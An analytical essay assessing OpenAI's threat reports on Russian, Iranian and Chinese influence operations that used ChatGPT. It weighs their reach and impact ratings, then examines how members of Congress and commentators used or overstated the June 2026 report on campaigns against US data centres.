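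The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Johnson reported that they spread fake audio in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, another fake clip had a water company employee claim that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency, but pointed to the operators' interest in Politology, a successor to the Russian mercenary force Wagner Group.

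Johnson linked the operation's Category 5 rating to fact-checks and official denials such as Bolivia's. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributed the rating to a politician's public response, a more specific reason that fits the scale better. In an internal report, the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who say they support Bandera.

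A Peruvian outlet had reported that the event took place, and the politician's response was public. The evidence that the Russians caused the event is weaker, since it comes from their own report, and OpenAI found that they had taken credit for other events they did not cause. If they were exaggerating here too, the case for a 5 would be much weaker.

### Iran: invented journalists

The early Iranian cases were small, but Bogus Bylines, the second operation in the October 2026 report, was more successful. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered articles to editors, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches and draft internal reports. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, with the earliest from July 2025. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

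The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a campaign for hire but could not identify who ran it.

This case is easier to assess than most because journalists traced some of the articles. According to NPR, NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. Another invented author wrote for the American site Daily Kos, in the community section, where anyone can post without staff review. Johnson reported that many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

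### Did AI or the false fronts produce the wider reach?

The table gives the October 2026 ratings as Johnson reported them.

| Date | Operation | Origin | Main use of OpenAI's models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Telegram comments, code | 1 |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Comments, translation, articles | 2 |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Posts, research, code | 2 |
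| May 2024 | IUVM | Iran | Articles, website tags | 2 |
| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israeli company | Comments, articles, personas | 2 |
| Feb 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | Likely China | Spanish articles, comments | 4 |
| Feb 2026 | "Cyber special operations" | China | Editing status reports | None given |
| Feb 2026 | Fish Food | Likely Russia | Posts for Rybar and other accounts | High 3 |
| Feb 2026 | No Bell | Likely Russia | Articles, social media posts | Low 4 |
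| Feb 2026 | Trolling Stone | Russian-speaking users | Comments, articles | Low 4 |
| Aug 2026 | Burke Institute | Very likely Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Oct 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports, some fakes | 5 |
| Oct 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Articles, pitches, comments | 4 |

OpenAI had already put three operations in Category 4 before the October 2026 cases, which Johnson described as the first that the company considered high-impact. The October cases did include its first Category 5 rating.

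Every operation rated 4 or higher got its material into news outlets, but that largely follows from the definition of Category 4. A newspaper article with ten readers can be rated higher than a tweet with 150,000 views.

Comparisons within a single operation are better evidence. The people behind Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT both for comments, which went almost unnoticed, and for articles, which appeared in outlets with existing readers. The same was true of Sponsored Discontent. The operators and the model stayed the same, so the difference in reach probably came from where the text appeared. OpenAI similarly concluded that campaigns in the October 2026 report that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

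A false front isn't enough on its own to reach an audience, however. The Burke Institute had a website, an index and a long list of borrowed names, but its posts got few views. If Dark Clark's rating of 5 came from the hoax in Peru, the Social Research Center doesn't explain it, because the operators said they had posed as an education authority there. Sponsored Discontent may have got into newspapers mostly by paying them.

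In some of these cases, AI also did more than save time. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians behind Dark Clark were using AI as a shortcut, much as other office workers do. He thought it mattered more to the Iranians, because it gave them English that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A few years ago, he said, such an operation would have struggled a lot more. If he is right, OpenAI's distinction between producing text and reaching an audience is too sharp for Bogus Bylines, because fluent writing helped the operators get past editors and reach readers.

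Linvill had earlier co-written *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025), one of the few studies of AI's effect on a real propaganda outlet. It covers DCWeekly, a Russia-linked site that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other publications' articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site's owners may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not explain all of the growth, but the result supports OpenAI's view that AI makes operators more productive.

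In an earlier, more direct test of persuasion, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024) assigned 8,221 Americans to read real propaganda, articles on the same themes by GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020), or nothing. Among those who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47.4% of those who read the originals. Even an old model could write propaganda that was nearly as persuasive as the human kind, at least immediately after people read it. But the researchers supplied the readers, while most of the operations in OpenAI's reports could not attract an audience.

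## How have policymakers used the reports, and what do critics say?

In June 2026 OpenAI published a report on Chinese accounts that had posted about American data centres. Members of Congress used it as evidence of a foreign threat and in the dispute over whether to build more data centres. OpenAI has backed election bills, but it has mostly argued for them without relying on its threat reports.

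### OpenAI's support for election bills

In May 2024 OpenAI prepared a short slide presentation for the California Senate's elections committee. It listed the company's election safeguards and a $2 million fund, created with Microsoft, to teach election authorities and civil society about AI. On one slide, OpenAI said it regularly took down accounts associated with foreign influence operations, and linked to its February 2024 report, which was about state-affiliated hackers. OpenAI did not publish its first report on influence operations until 30 May, so it may not have had a more relevant report to link to.

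On 14 May 2024 OpenAI endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from a bipartisan group of six US senators. It would have banned deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions to protect free speech. Congress did not pass it that year. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed a new version, S. 1213, which would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity.

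OpenAI also endorsed the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 2346). The bill would require the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election offices, to issue voluntary guidelines on the uses and risks of AI in running elections. When OpenAI updated its election statement on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, it still listed both as proposals.

OpenAI didn't base these endorsements on its threat reports. The first endorsement came 16 days before its first report on influence operations, and in 2026 it presented the bills alongside its work on image watermarks. S. 1213 would ban deceptive content about candidates, so it wouldn't cover most of what the threat reports describe, such as an invented journalist's article about a war or a fake American's complaints about electricity bills. Neither bill would require much of OpenAI, at least as the company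 describes them, since one restricts people who distribute deceptive content and the other produces advice for election offices.

OpenAI makes a broader political argument in its threat reports. It opened the June 2026 report with its mission to build "democratic AI", meaning AI shaped by democratic principles and governed by "common-sense rules". It contrasted this with "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", the use of AI for surveillance, censorship and control. OpenAI also described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership and of democratic AI. This makes a foreign campaign against data centres look like an attack on democracy as well as on an industry. But someone could accept all of OpenAI's evidence about the accounts and still think the United States should build fewer data centres.

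### The June 2026 report

OpenAI published the report on 10 June, during a dispute over AI data centres. Residents in both Republican and Democratic areas were objecting to the data centres' effects on electricity bills and water supplies. The report described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned, both of which likely originated in China.

It called the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for English comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. For example, they requested comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays in advance for power to be available at peak demand. They based the strips on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material next to links to real news stories. Although the campaign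 opposed data centres, one of the hashtags was #datacentersuccess.

The operators lied about who they were, but much of what they posted was ordinary political argument. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that the campaign used facts that "happen to be true". (Data centre developers dispute that they are to blame for rising electricity prices.)

The same cluster also targeted critics of the Chinese government. The operators asked OpenAI's models for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but the models refused to write personal attacks on him. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's "dark side".

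OpenAI published little evidence for its conclusion that these operators likely worked for a private Chinese contractor with provincial governments as clients. It named neither the contractor nor its clients, and quoted no contract or instruction from an official. It did describe work reports that the operators had edited with ChatGPT, including a plan for Facebook that covered believable personas, paid advertising and backup accounts. Documents like this suggest an organised team that reported to a boss, but a marketing agency with only private clients might write something similar. The attacks on dissidents, including insults to Teacher Li, are better evidence of a government client, because a private company would have little reason to pay for them.

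The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against US trade and technology policy. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. In one, Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall that reads "Global Future", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. The operators also requested material in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, and some of their other content used anti-Jewish tropes.

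They also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would monitor public opinion online, collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

OpenAI linked the Tech and Tariffs cluster to X accounts that had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which OpenAI said was entirely false. None of these accounts seemed to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI based the link on their behaviour. They repeatedly promoted accounts from the cluster, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted the post looked fake. This is decent evidence that the two groups worked together.

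The evidence about their motive is weaker. OpenAI compared the claims to a 2022 Chinese campaign against rare-earth companies, including Lynas, which planned a processing plant in Texas. It also noted that the new claims followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a strategic priority. That timing would fit a campaign to protect Chinese industry, but it doesn't show that anyone in government ordered one. OpenAI was also the target, so it was investigating an attack on its own reputation.

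Neither cluster seems to have reached many real people. OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale because the activity stayed on X and most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. It gave no rating for Data Center Bandwagon in the report or in *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), its separate page on the case. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* reported that the company had rated the two campaigns 1 and 2, so Data Center Bandwagon was presumably in Category 2. That doesn't necessarily mean it had more readers, since an operation can reach Category 2 just by posting on a second platform. OpenAI didn't publish the number of accounts, posts or views for either cluster.

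### Which officials relied on the report?

Some members of Congress suspected foreign involvement well before OpenAI published anything about it. In March 2026 Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that China and Russia might be feeding the American press misinformation about data centres. He added that he wasn't sure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Suggests China May Be Behind Negative Data Center Sentiment in U.S* (2026).

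By 4 June Guthrie was more confident. He and two colleagues wrote to the director of the FBI and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, citing "strong evidence" of foreign influence and asking for a briefing by 18 June. As Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the three relied on work by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, and Power The Future, a right-leaning energy group. Both groups pointed to funding, similar messages and shared ideology, but neither had established that a foreign government coordinated with any particular American campaign. When a reporter asked Trump on 4 June whether Chinese funding worried him, he said it didn't.

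Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department for an investigation on 10 June, the day OpenAI's report came out. His request did not cite OpenAI (Cotton, 2026). Its two footnotes cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and a 2023 New York Times article about Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States.

| Date (2026) | Official action | Did it use OpenAI's report? |
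|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Guthrie's letter to the FBI and White House advisers | No, it came six days earlier |
| 10 June | Cotton's letter to the Justice Department | No, it cited other sources |
| 10 June | Statement by Representative John Moolenaar | Yes, as its main evidence |
| 21 July | Letter from six House members to the Justice Department | Yes, in its first footnote |

Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used the report much as OpenAI might have hoped, saying in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres, that "some elements in China" were trying to exploit the debate, and that his committee would keep investigating. The committee also wrote that OpenAI had found "no authentic engagement", but that phrase isn't in the published report. OpenAI said more cautiously that neither campaign appeared to have gained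 much. The misquotation makes the campaigns look slightly less successful than OpenAI's wording does, so it did little to help Moolenaar's case.

The July letter stretched the evidence further. In it, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans cited OpenAI for the general point that foreign-linked groups might be shaping debates about AI, then asked the Justice Department to investigate whether American nonprofits were breaking disclosure laws, including the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the government. The letter also suggested that existing disclosure laws might be inadequate, which comes closer to using a threat report to support legislation than OpenAI's own endorsements do.

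But OpenAI had described fake accounts run from China and had not accused any American nonprofit, donor or local campaign of wrongdoing. For those accusations, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and news coverage, including a Fox News story from 29 June about a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

X also reported similar activity in August. It said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy in ways that could manipulate the debate. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, the posts included cartoons of data centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) had described images of executives and robots carrying bags of money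 in OpenAI's case. X may therefore have found some of the same accounts. If so, its disclosure would support OpenAI's finding but would not reveal a second campaign.

IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reported that Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute cited the X figures on 15 September at a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on covert foreign influence. Lyman also said that groups in Singham's network had contributed to delays or cuts affecting about $23.6 billion of proposed AI infrastructure. He told the subcommittee that there was a foreign campaign and that Americans also had genuine concerns. The $23.6 billion figure concerns open campaigning by American groups, so neither OpenAI's nor X's evidence about fake accounts can support it.

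Congress also has fewer government experts who could check such claims. Legis1 (2026) reported that the government had closed three offices that dealt with foreign influence: an FBI task force, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once directed. The last center's reduced functions were to move to other intelligence offices. These closures probably leave lawmakers more dependent on companies and advocacy groups, many of which have a stake in what lawmakers conclude.

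### How headlines and commentators changed the finding

OpenAI concluded that the operators likely originated in China and that some likely worked for a contractor with provincial clients. It found no sign that they had changed public opinion. Many retellings included stronger claims about who was responsible or how much the campaigns had achieved.

Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026), overstated the effect by implying that the accounts had increased opposition. The article itself opened with the weaker claim that they had "sought to stir up" opposition. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, referred to "China-backed operatives" but also reported that OpenAI had seen no evidence of widespread success.

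The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, made a similar change when quoting OpenAI, which had written that "PRC-origin influence operators" were testing narratives against AI infrastructure. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) quoted the words about testing narratives but attributed the testing to "Beijing." It then called for sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them. The government would need to identify those people to sanction them, and OpenAI named none of them.

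In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, Rosen (2026) described China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate but later acknowledged that the campaign seemed to have had little effect. He also used OpenAI's report to criticise Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The report doesn't mention either of them, and a foreign operation's support for a policy doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

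Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* warned against using the report's findings to dismiss local concerns, but it mistakenly called the operators "state-backed Chinese hackers". OpenAI hadn't established that the state backed them, and it didn't describe any hacking by them.

### Did OpenAI have a conflict of interest?

OpenAI needs data centres to run its models, so it benefits if people associate opposition to these centres with China. The Next Web called the timing of the report convenient for this reason. Gizmodo added that if opponents are repeating foreign propaganda, developers can present construction as a patriotic duty.

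Other people with money in AI were already making stronger accusations with less evidence. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge planned data centre in Utah, had accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government, which both denied. One, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed that China was funnelling millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

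Polls also suggest that foreign influence isn't needed to explain opposition to data centres. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% opposed new ones in their area, up 12 points since February and March. A Harvard/MIT poll found much less opposition, with 40% in support and 32% opposed, so the level seems to depend a lot on when and how pollsters ask. But even 32% is tens of millions of adults, too many to be explained by a few cartoons that hardly anyone saw on X.

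OpenAI did not claim that they could. In the report, it called the debate legitimate and said the campaigns mattered for what they revealed about the operators' intentions. Nimmo told reporters more bluntly that "the debate existed already." He said that OpenAI had seen no signs of success and that many people on both sides held reasonable and sincere views. These caveats, which OpenAI put in the report's introduction, made the finding less useful to anyone who wanted to blame China for the opposition.

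The findings of Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, broadly agree with OpenAI's finding that the effort was small. "We haven't found much," he told NPR of his team's search for a coordinated Chinese campaign. Chinese bots weren't posting much about American data centres, and state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own. He couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them, since real people were already making the argument.

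The conflict of interest therefore seems to matter more for OpenAI's decision to give the accounts so much attention than for the evidence about them. OpenAI gave these two small clusters of accounts their own report, with an introduction about American technological leadership, whereas it had placed more successful operations, such as Fish Food and No Bell, in a collection with other cases. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this, because an official told reporters that it appeared to be the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the data centre debate. But novelty and self-interest both favoured publication, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, or whether OpenAI would have given the same prominence to a foreign campaign that praised data centres.
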